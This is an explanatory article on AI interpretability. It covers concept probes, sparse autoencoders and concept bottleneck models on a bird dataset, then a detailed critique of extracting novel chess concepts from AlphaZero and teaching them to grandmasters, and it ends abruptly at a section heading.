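# Concepts that capable AI systems use and humans have no words for

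## What would it mean for a model to have a concept that people lack?

A neural network learns its task from examples, without anyone telling it what a beak is or why a castled king is safer. Training adjusts millions of numerical settings to improve the network's answers, and internal categories that help with the task form along the way. AI researchers who work on interpretability try to identify these categories. They have mostly looked for human ones, such as colours and textures in image models or king safety in chess programs. Now that some AI systems outperform the best people at certain tasks, researchers also ask whether part of that skill depends on concepts no person has formed.

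The best-known candidate is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, the 37th of their second game, surprised both Lee and the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that it may have come from a general pattern that people had not thought of and have yet to work out. If so, interpretability is useful for more than checking machines for faults. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes it as a way to pass knowledge from superhuman models back to people. But a strange, strong move has several possible explanations, and "a concept that people lack" can mean several things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the tools that researchers use to look inside a network.

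### Looking inside a bird classifier

Bird identification is a common test bed. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A network for this task passes a photograph's pixels through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. For a photograph x, one layer's activations form a list a(x) of m numbers, which one can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. The last layer turns the list it receives into a score for each species.

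The m numbers have no labels, so to find out whether a layer distinguishes hooked beaks, a researcher collects photographs with and without them and records the layer's activations for both groups. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum w·a(x) + b, which should be positive for hooked beaks and negative otherwise. If the probe also sorts photographs it was not fitted to, the layer holds information about hooked beaks in an easily readable form. The weights w define a direction in activation space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, calls this direction a concept activation vector, or concept vector for short. "Wing colour" would need several such vectors, one for brown, one for buff and so on.

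*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that the vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, can be entangled with other concepts (a "hooked beak" direction may partly be a "seabird" direction), and can depend on where the concept appears in the image. A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and checking how the network's answer changes.

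A probe starts from a concept that the researcher already has, so it cannot turn up one that nobody has. A sparse autoencoder works from the other end. It is a second network that learns from the activations alone, without human labels, to rewrite each a(x) as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

a(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Usually n is larger than m, and training penalises solutions in which many of the f values differ from zero. Each dictionary entry is called a "feature". Someone then looks at the photographs on which a feature is most active and tries to work out what they share. It may be hooked beaks, or it may be nothing that anyone can put into words, in which case the feature could be an unnamed concept or a by-product of the autoencoder. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on artificial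 languages in which such features tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation.

One can also build the concepts into a model from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the classifier into two parts. The first, g, maps a photograph to a set of concept values, and the second, f, maps those values to a species. The prediction is f(g(x)), so everything the model uses about the photograph has to pass through the concept values. Each concept has its own unit in the middle layer, as the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) explains, and the training data must include concept labels as well as species labels. The bird version has 112 units. For the same dataset, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists bird concepts such as "dagger beak", "hooked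 seabird beak", "buff wing" and "striped breast".

Bottleneck models are attractive because a user can intervene. If the model has the wing colour wrong, the user can correct that value by hand and see whether the predicted species changes. Koh and colleagues found that the named units gave the wrong value for about 3 per cent of attributes, compared with 9 per cent for linear probes on an ordinary network. The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate at identifying species, getting between 19.9 and 24.3 per cent of the test photographs wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

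### What counts as a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge, such as the concept of a beak. It counts as knowledge because it helps with a task, in this case picking out beaks on birds, and as a unit because it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. They test for a concept by checking whether one agent can teach it to another, which then does better on the task. In their study, the first agents taught this way were earlier, weaker versions of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

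*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept more loosely, as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, such as "neuron 1383 fires". By that definition, it is trivially true that every network has many concepts that people lack. Requiring a concept to be useful and transferable makes the question substantive.

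Schut and colleagues also assume that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in activation space. They call this a strong assumption supported by a surprising amount of evidence, and accept that they may miss some concepts because of it. Pierucci and colleagues point to one of the known exceptions, language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Schut and colleagues draw two partly overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what the machine represents. Concepts that the machine has and people lack are in M − H, the part of M outside H. There is good evidence that the two circles overlap. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

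The boundaries between these sets are less sharp than the diagram suggests. Hewitt and colleagues expect even concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection, so a unit that tracks positive and negative sentiment fairly well probably departs from the human notion in systematic ways. H also depends on which humans we mean. The crowdworkers who labelled the bird photographs had no birding expertise, and some labelled a belly red when others called it rufous. No one knows how large M − H is, because the methods for finding concepts favour those in the overlap. Probes need a human label, and Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers commonly judge even label-free methods by whether the results make sense to a person.

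Papers also differ on what they include in M − H. Schut and colleagues include new connections between existing concepts. Pierucci and colleagues exclude combinations, arguing that anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand a mermaid. Their claim is stronger, but they word it inconsistently, sometimes referring to distinctions for which no human concept exists and sometimes to distinctions that humans are incapable of representing. A concept can stop fitting the first description once somebody learns it.

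### Four grades of unnamed concept

An unnamed concept is structure that a model uses for its task and that people have no established word for. It can be any of the following.

1. Unworded: people already recognise the distinction and merely have no word for it.
2. Recombined: the model combines or weights known concepts in a new way.
3. Learnable: the concept is new, and people can acquire it.
4. Unlearnable: people cannot acquire it.

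People often have concepts that their language has no single word for. Russian speakers have to choose between words for a lighter and a darker blue where English has one broad term, and English needs a whole phrase for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness. Suppose that a feature in the bird network responds to a certain way of holding the tail. If birders look at a handful of examples and at once sort new photographs as the feature does, and agree with one another, then they have the concept and lack only a word for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* measures a person's grasp of a concept by how accurately they predict its value on new cases. A word would still be useful. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may do for any concept, but argue that conversation would suffer if people had to describe a house every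 time they wanted to mention one.

The evidence that a concept recombines familiar ones is that it can be reconstructed from them. Imagine a unit that gives a striped breast double weight when the beak is cone-shaped and no weight when the wing is grey. Nobody uses that rule, but every birder knows its parts. A researcher would fit a formula that predicts the unit's activity from the known concepts, check it on new photographs, and then replace the unit with the formula to see whether the network still gives the same answers. The formula has to be short, because 112 yes-or-no attributes have 2¹¹² possible combinations, about 5 × 10³³, and a long enough table of them could imitate many kinds of units without explaining any.

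Many of the concepts found in AlphaZero seem close to this grade, in which a new concept recombines familiar ones. Schut and colleagues describe one whose elements chess players already knew from other contexts; the surprise was that they were used together. They also warn that any description in words will make a new concept resemble old ones, because the words belong to the old ones. A description that makes a concept sound like a combination of familiar ones is therefore poor evidence that it is nothing more.

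Researchers can show that a concept is new to people only if people fail at first on cases that require it, and short formulas over known concepts also fail to capture it. To show that people have then learned the concept, researchers need to find that they improve on cases they have not seen, and improve more than others who spent the same time on ordinary examples. Without that comparison, the lesson may only have alerted people to look for odd answers, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise about their own results with four chess grandmasters. The choice of learner also matters, because a beginner's failure is weak evidence about what a champion could learn. Hewitt and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea of a zone just beyond a learner's present ability that help can bring within reach.

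The claim that a concept is unlearnable is the hardest to support, because the evidence consists of failures to teach it, and each failure could instead be due to bad examples, too little time, or the wrong pupils. Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a candidate: researchers can find the same structure across contexts, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to describe it stay weak or unstable. A feature with all three would be real and uninterpreted, but not necessarily uninterpretable, and they grant that it might later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

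Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. If a layer has N possible states, there are 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups, far more than people could describe in practice. If the number of states is infinite, finite descriptions cannot cover every division even in principle, because the descriptions are countable and the divisions are not. The mathematics is sound, but nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and no network would use them, and they treat the existence of real cases as an empirical question. A teaching experiment could establish at most a narrower claim, such as that experts of a given strength did not learn the concept in a given number of hours by the methods tried.

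### Calculation and accidents of the data

A machine can outperform people without using any concept that people lack. Schut and colleagues list computing power as a source of superhuman ability, separate from new knowledge and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge. Early chess engines, for example, judged positions by human rules and won because they examined orders of magnitude more variations than a person can. A program that identifies birds by comparing each photograph with millions of stored ones might likewise beat an expert through storage and speed.

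A concept differs from calculation in that it can be reused. Someone who learns a concept from a few positions can apply it to the next one without extra calculation, whereas a long search resolves only the position it started from. One can therefore test how much of the machine's advantage depends on calculation by restricting its search and seeing how much of the advantage remains. The result needs careful interpretation because AlphaZero trains its network to match the results of its own search, so what began as calculation can become a concept in the network.

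Accidental patterns in the data are more misleading. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that during training each species always appeared in one kind of place, such as forest paths for the black-billed cuckoo. For the test they shuffled the pairings, and the cuckoo appeared in coffee shops. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of these photographs. It had learned to use the scenery, a stable feature that helped on the training photographs and drove its answers.

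Scenery would even pass a teaching test, because a person who learned to guess "cuckoo" from a forest path would do better on unseen photographs from the same collection. Only a test that breaks the link between bird and background would reveal this, so evidence for a learnable concept has to include cases from outside the collection in which the model found it. A camera quirk that accompanied one species would, unlike a forest path, have no name, and could easily be mistaken for an exciting discovery. Habitat is a real clue that birders use, so the line between a clue and an accident is not always sharp. A background counts as an accident when its link to the species fails in the places where people want to use the model.

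The bottleneck models did better on the shuffled backgrounds, with errors of 48 to 50 per cent. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds and the model ties it less closely to any of them. But the units' own error rate was about 7 per cent, twice the rate for the original photographs, which suggests that units with names like "black wing" still responded partly to scenery.

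### What the labels of a concept layer can describe

A concept layer can only have labels for concepts that somebody thought to name, and in practice it covers only some of those. The bird dataset started with 312 attributes, each marked on each photograph by a single crowdworker. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were marked as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species shared. The vote erases differences between males and females or young and old, and the second step removes any mark unique to one species, which may be what a birder looks for. In their second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, they kept 10 of 18 clinical signs and left out cysts, among others, as too rare to learn from.

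Because the labels are assigned by species, some photographs also carry labels for body parts that are out of sight, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out. If the beak is hidden, the unit has to rely on some other part of the picture to match the beak label.

Those omissions all concern things that have names. Annotators can label only the concepts on the form, so an unnamed concept of any grade is missing from the start. If identifying the species depends on it, the model either loses accuracy or passes the information through another route. The figures from Koh and colleagues are compatible with both. The two versions whose concept units learned from the labels alone had errors of 24.0 and 24.3 per cent. A third version, in which training for the species task could also adjust the concept values, had an error of 19.9 per cent. Its units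 also matched their labels slightly better, which is somewhat reassuring. But a unit can match its yes-or-no label for "buff wing" while its exact value carries other information about the bird, an effect known as leakage.

Koh and colleagues also suggest handling incomplete concept sets by adding a residual channel, a direct path from the photograph to the answer. They note that with this channel, a user who corrects "wing colour" by hand can no longer be sure of having changed everything the model uses about the wing.

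## How were new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

To find concepts that people might lack, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chooses with those it considers and rejects. They looked for directions in the network's activations that could account for the choice, then discarded those that were useless to another player or too close to human chess. They described the method in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in PNAS in 2025.

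### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours by playing against itself, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The same design also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which *Learning to Play* (2026) ranks as the strongest conventional program of the time. Unlike earlier engines, AlphaZero had no human rules for judging positions, so any chess concepts in its network formed during training.

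The network receives a position as a list of 7,616 numbers and passes it through 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that each add a correction to the numbers they receive. It outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move that the policy rates highest. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by following one line at a time from the current position. At each position s on the way down, the search takes the move a with the highest total of

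Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average value of the lines tried so far through that move, and P is the probability that the policy gives it. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore also explores moves that have a high probability under the policy but have rarely been tried. When a line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages for every move on the line. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

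After playing games against itself, AlphaZero adjusts its policy towards the moves that the search favoured and its value estimates towards the results of the games. The improved network then guides the next searches.

McGrath and colleagues had looked for human concepts only in AlphaZero's neural network. The new method also needs the search tree, which records the continuations AlphaZero selected and those it rejected.

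### From a plan to a vector

In one position that Schut and colleagues describe, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues aim to find a vector that accounts for AlphaZero's preference for this plan and also applies in other positions.

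The search for such vectors began with positions from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers took two versions of the program that differed by 75 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, which means the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. They kept the positions where the two policies ranked different moves first. The preprint by Schut and colleagues reports 3,974 such positions. A concept behind one of these disagreements probably formed late in training, which makes it more likely to be complex. Some of the disagreements may also be near-ties, in which either move is good enough.

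For each position, the method takes the line that AlphaZero considers best and a rejected line from the same search tree. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The method then looks for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, which is meant to keep irrelevant information out of a concept. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every depth up to T.

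As printed, the problem is solved by a vector of zeros, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude this solution, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line. Suppose a layer has only three units, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 1, −1) at the first depth and (2, −3, 1) at the second. With a margin of 1, the best vector is (0.5, 0, 0). It gives weight only to the first unit, which is more active on the chosen line at both depths, and none to the other two, whose differences change sign.

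Requiring the vector to distinguish the two lines at every depth connects it to a plan. Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions with a reason behind it, and assume that similar situations give rise to similar reasons. In the queen example, a direction that tracked pressure on the black king would presumably fail, since the capture on h5 increases that pressure. A direction that tracked the regrouping of White's pieces could pass. But so could a direction that recorded only that the rook had not captured on h5, since this also distinguishes the two lines at every depth.

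To make such accidents less likely, the researchers add more rejected lines. Some leave the chosen line at the first move and others later, as late as five moves before its end. The same v must satisfy the constraints for all of them. The researchers also hope the extra comparisons will keep one vector from mixing several unrelated concepts.

A player may also choose a line for what it avoids, such as the loss of a piece. In these cases, the method reverses the inequality so that the chosen line scores lower on v. If the concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the constraints cover every second position. If the two lines have similar values and similar numbers of visits, AlphaZero's preference may be arbitrary, so the researchers leave that pair out.

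One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 units, so v has 16,384 entries, while a line and its rejected alternatives might supply a few dozen constraints. Many different vectors will usually satisfy those constraints, so finding one is not evidence that AlphaZero has a corresponding concept. The researchers accept that some or many of their vectors apply to a single position or represent concepts that people already know.

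The better evidence is that the same vector also works on other positions. For each candidate, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on more positions and keep those where the vector again scores the chosen line above a rejected one at every depth. They call these positions the concept's prototypes. Some positions will pass this test by luck. If a meaningless vector had an even chance of satisfying each of ten independent constraints, it would satisfy all ten in about one of every 1,024 positions, or about four in 4,000. But positions one move apart have similar activations, so the constraints are far from independent and the real rate must be higher. The prototypes therefore need a further test of whether they have anything useful in common.

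### A check on named concepts

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They fitted a vector to some examples of each concept and checked whether its constraints also held on others. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that at layer 19, the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value parts, the constraints held on between 76 and 100 per cent of the test data. An arbitrary direction would satisfy a single comparison about half the time, so the vectors had generalised beyond the examples they were fitted to. Results for individual concepts varied more, and the lowest was zero. The method can therefore miss a concept that people already know, and it may miss unknown ones too.

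The preprint also includes an amplification test of whether AlphaZero uses a concept. The researchers strengthen the concept by moving the network's activations along its vector, then check whether the network's play shifts towards what the concept recommends. A change of move alone is not enough, since a large push in almost any direction will disturb the output.

The filters for new concepts do not test whether a concept influences the model. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats this verification as a separate stage between finding a concept and translating it for people. The main evidence that the unnamed chess concepts are useful comes from teaching them to another network.

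### Teaching the concept to an earlier AlphaZero

The learner in the teaching test is a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. Schut and colleagues measure what it knows about a concept by its overlap with the final version, the share of the concept's prototypes on which the two policies prefer the same move:

overlap = (prototypes on which student and teacher prefer the same move) / (all prototypes tested)

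The student is the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agrees with the teacher on fewer than one in five prototypes (an overlap below 0.2).

They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They adjust the student's move probabilities towards the teacher's on the training positions, then measure the overlap again on the test positions. Because the student has not trained on the test positions, memorising answers cannot explain an improvement.

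A student could still improve merely because it is copying a stronger player. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's moves as answers. The students trained on prototypes improved more on new prototypes of the same concept than those trained on random positions. In the results they show, which start from a version saved after 16,000 training iterations, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations to reach (the preprint gave 10,000 to 100,000). The comparison with self-play somewhat overstates the benefit of the prototypes, since a student that copies answers ought to learn faster than one that has to discover them, so the random positions are the fairer control.

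The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. If the prototypes had taught one specific concept, most of the benefit should have appeared where that concept applies. The improvement on random positions suggests that the prototypes were partly better training material, perhaps because they were harder or had clearer answers. A stricter control would train students on equally difficult positions from other concepts. If students still learned more from the prototypes of the concept being tested, that would show that the vector groups positions that share something a player can use.

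This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, but they do not report how many candidates had no suitable student and how many the student failed to learn. A candidate that every available student already understood was probably basic, and little was lost by dropping it. But a candidate that a student could not learn from a small set of examples might have been worthless, or it might have been one of the strangest and most valuable concepts in the network.

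The filter discards both kinds of failure, so the method cannot show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn. It also favours concepts that are easy to teach by example. The grandmasters later studied only concepts that a weaker network had learned, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. An earlier version of AlphaZero is also a poor substitute for a person. It shares the teacher's architecture and part of its training, so it may easily learn concepts that baffle a grandmaster.

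### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A teachable concept may not be new, so Schut and colleagues looked for signs of new knowledge by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between grandmasters. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations at several layers. They then calculated the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to reconstruct them all, and used it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

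| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The researchers searched for new concepts in layer 19 and in layer 23, which belongs to the policy part of the network, because AlphaZero's games had a higher rank at those layers. They also expected later layers to contain more complex concepts and to influence the choice of move more.

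*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for looking there. It studied a different chess network, a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers seem to depend on something other than these concepts in their familiar form, which could be new concepts or the same ones in an encoding that is harder to read.

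At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games do, so at least 412 of AlphaZero's directions must lie outside the human set. The true number could be much larger. The two ranks add up to 16,126, which is less than the 16,384 dimensions available, so the ranks alone do not establish that the two sets overlap. They also allow for many directions that occur in human games but not in AlphaZero's.

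A direction is also not the same thing as a concept. AlphaZero's games might contain a greater variety of positions, which alone would raise the rank. Schut and colleagues respond that the rank of the inputs is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human games, at 728 compared with 730. This check is reasonable but weak, because the rank of the inputs is largely insensitive to how often pieces occur in particular combinations, and the later layers respond to those combinations. Two collections of games could look equally varied at the input and still differ greatly by layer 19. Computed ranks also depend on how small a variation has to be before the calculation treats it as zero, which matters when the gap is only about 5 per cent.

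The ranks describe whole collections of games, so the researchers needed another measure for individual concepts. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the main directions of variation in a set of data and puts them in order of importance. For each concept vector v, they took the k most important directions u₁, …, uₖ from one set of games and found the weighted sum that came closest to v:

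E(v, k) = the smallest possible distance between v and β₁u₁ + … + βₖuₖ

They did this once with directions from human games and once with directions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty(v, k) = E_human(v, k) − E_AlphaZero(v, k)

If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.1. Using the same k for both prevents the set with the higher rank from winning merely because it has more directions. Schut and colleagues calculated the score for a range of values of k and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better every time. (Their printed formula takes the directions from a matrix whose columns have one entry per position, when it needs one entry per unit of the layer. This appears to be a slip in the notation.)

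The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would also pass the novelty filter.

### What the novelty score can establish

The score is meant to identify concepts in M − H, which the machine has and people lack. But it compares the two sets of games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so it measures how AlphaZero represents positions that people reached, not how people understand them.

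This can produce errors in both directions. Suppose that in a grandmaster game White should regroup by playing the queen to c1, but neither player notices. When the researchers pass that position through AlphaZero, the network may still represent the regrouping plan. The concept would then count as present in human games, although no human had it, and the filter might reject a real discovery.

The opposite error would be to count familiar concepts as new. AlphaZero's games last longer than human games and may lead to positions that grandmasters seldom reach. The network may need extra directions to represent these positions, even if a grandmaster would understand them immediately. Human players also avoid some positions because they understand them well, so records of their games contain little of that knowledge.

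The order of the directions also biases the score. The calculation puts directions with the most variation first, so a concept that appears in both sets but matters more often in AlphaZero's games will be easier to reconstruct from the first few of AlphaZero's directions. It may therefore get a positive score even though people know it. Requiring a positive score for every k reduces this risk, but the rule sets no minimum difference, so a concept can pass by a small margin.

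The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games. A vector fitted to activations from those games should be easier to reconstruct from the main directions of those activations, whether or not it represents anything new. The pass rate of nearly three-quarters among the remaining concepts is therefore less impressive than it sounds. A useful check would be to fit vectors for well-known human concepts to AlphaZero's games and count how many pass the filter as novel. A positive score would be weak evidence about human knowledge if most of them passed, and much stronger evidence if few did.

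Schut and colleagues say they used a numerical score because they found it hard to judge novelty without a detailed description of each concept, which their method does not produce. The score is a sensible way to narrow thousands of vectors down to few enough for people to examine, but it is less suited to proving that nobody has a given concept.

### Concepts the method cannot see, and what the survivors mean

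The search covers only sparse, linear vectors in two layers, so it may miss concepts that are non-linear or that AlphaZero spreads across thousands of units. Schut and colleagues also fit one concept to each plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may depend on several. For example, a queen retreat might prepare an attack on one side of the board and prevent one on the other, and the method would have to represent both reasons with a single vector.

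Another difficulty is that concept vectors can be entangled. In her thesis, Schut studies this with artificial images in which she controls how often red shapes are triangles. As the association grows stronger, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" become more alike. In chess, many useful ideas appear together because good positions tend to have several good features. A vector that looks like one new concept might be a blend of two old ones that AlphaZero often uses in the same plan.

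Schut and colleagues looked for clues to what each surviving vector represents by fitting a graph that links the new concepts to labelled ones, including concepts from Stockfish. The strength of a link depends on how closely two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One new concept had a positive link to White's space, roughly the area of the board that White controls, which matched the researchers' impression that the concept's plans often gain space. The link from White's space back to the new concept was negative, which they explain by noting that space is easier to gain when a player starts with little of it. Both explanations are plausible, but the opposite signs would have been almost as easy to explain, so the graph is more useful for suggesting interpretations than for testing them.

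The verbal descriptions are even less precise. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. They gave the grandmasters the prototypes as puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions, and left out the labels.

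## Did the grandmasters learn something new?

All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. The trial was small and had no control group, so it can't show whether they acquired new concepts, changed how they used old ones, or learned what kind of answer to expect. Larger studies of Go players and of an online task give firmer evidence that people can learn from machines, but those studies did not test concepts taken from a network's activations.

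### The three phases

The four grandmasters rank among the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all have held world titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they chose a move in four positions for each concept. In the second, they studied the same positions together with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers divided the positions between the first and third phases at random so that neither phase would be systematically harder.

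Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total includes the second phase, which repeats the first, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions. Players had four worked examples to learn each concept from. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
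| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. The PNAS version adds the counts, but it lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which would be 47 per cent. The 6-percentage-point improvement listed beside it fits 7 of 16. Either the 15 is an error, or the player skipped a puzzle and the researchers counted it as wrong.

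### How much the scores can support

Together, the four players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it, a rise from 25 to 46 per cent. If the answers were all independent of one another, luck alone would produce a difference this large about two to four times in a hundred, depending on the statistical test used.

The answers are not independent, because they come from four people and 13 concepts. A player who was tired in the first phase, or who worked out what sort of move the puzzles required, would change a dozen answers at once. Puzzles from one concept may also be easy or hard together. A more cautious test treats each player as a single result, which leaves four improvements of about 42, 25, 17 and 6 percentage points. A standard t-test on those four numbers gives a p-value of 0.06, meaning that if the lesson had no effect, there would be a 6%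 chance of an average at least this far from zero. Scoring the fourth player out of 15 puzzles lowers the p-value to 0.045. The result is suggestive at best, because one puzzle can move it across the usual threshold of 0.05.

Schut and colleagues calculated significance by concept. On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept in the third phase than in the first, with a reported standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The reported standard error looks too small, because whole-number scores that fit these results give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. That is still fair evidence of some improvement, if the concepts can be treated as independent.

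The trial is much weaker evidence about which concepts the players learned. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, which Schut and colleagues take to suggest that people could learn most of them, but four puzzles per phase are too few to show which ones were learned. If the lesson raised a player's chance of solving any puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent, scores would still fail to rise for four or five of the 13 concepts by chance, and in the trial they failed to rise for five. If the lesson had no effect, scores would still rise for four or five concepts by chance.

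Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger sample.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

Chess notation labels the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8, so 9.Bg5 means that White's ninth move puts a bishop on the square g5. In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings the bishop out and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. In its main line, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

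The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. Players usually value a queen at 9 points and a knight and bishop at 6 together, so by that count White has made a poor trade, even with the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues explain that the trade works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would have a losing position if the pawn were still on h7.

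In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero begins with 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that attacks nothing immediately. Five moves later in the main line, White pushes a pawn to b4, where Black can take it, even though White's king on b1 needs the pawn's cover. The sacrifice gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed both of AlphaZero's ideas at first and later described the plan with 21.Qd2 as "useful" but "not natural".

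Both plans start with a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear exactly what unites the two examples, or why AlphaZero would treat them as a distinct concept. They speculate that people can learn the concept, because the player's score on it rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. If a player solves two of eight puzzles, both will fall among the last four by chance about one time in five, so the increase is weak evidence by itself.

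In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a player did not learn. AlphaZero's answers to the concept's two example puzzles are 33.g4 and 18.a4, pawn advances on opposite sides of the board. Pawn advances are ordinary moves, so any new idea must lie in the reason for playing them at that moment. The player may have failed to find that reason from four examples, or the vector may have grouped positions that share no single idea, in which case there was nothing to learn.

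### What else could explain the improvement

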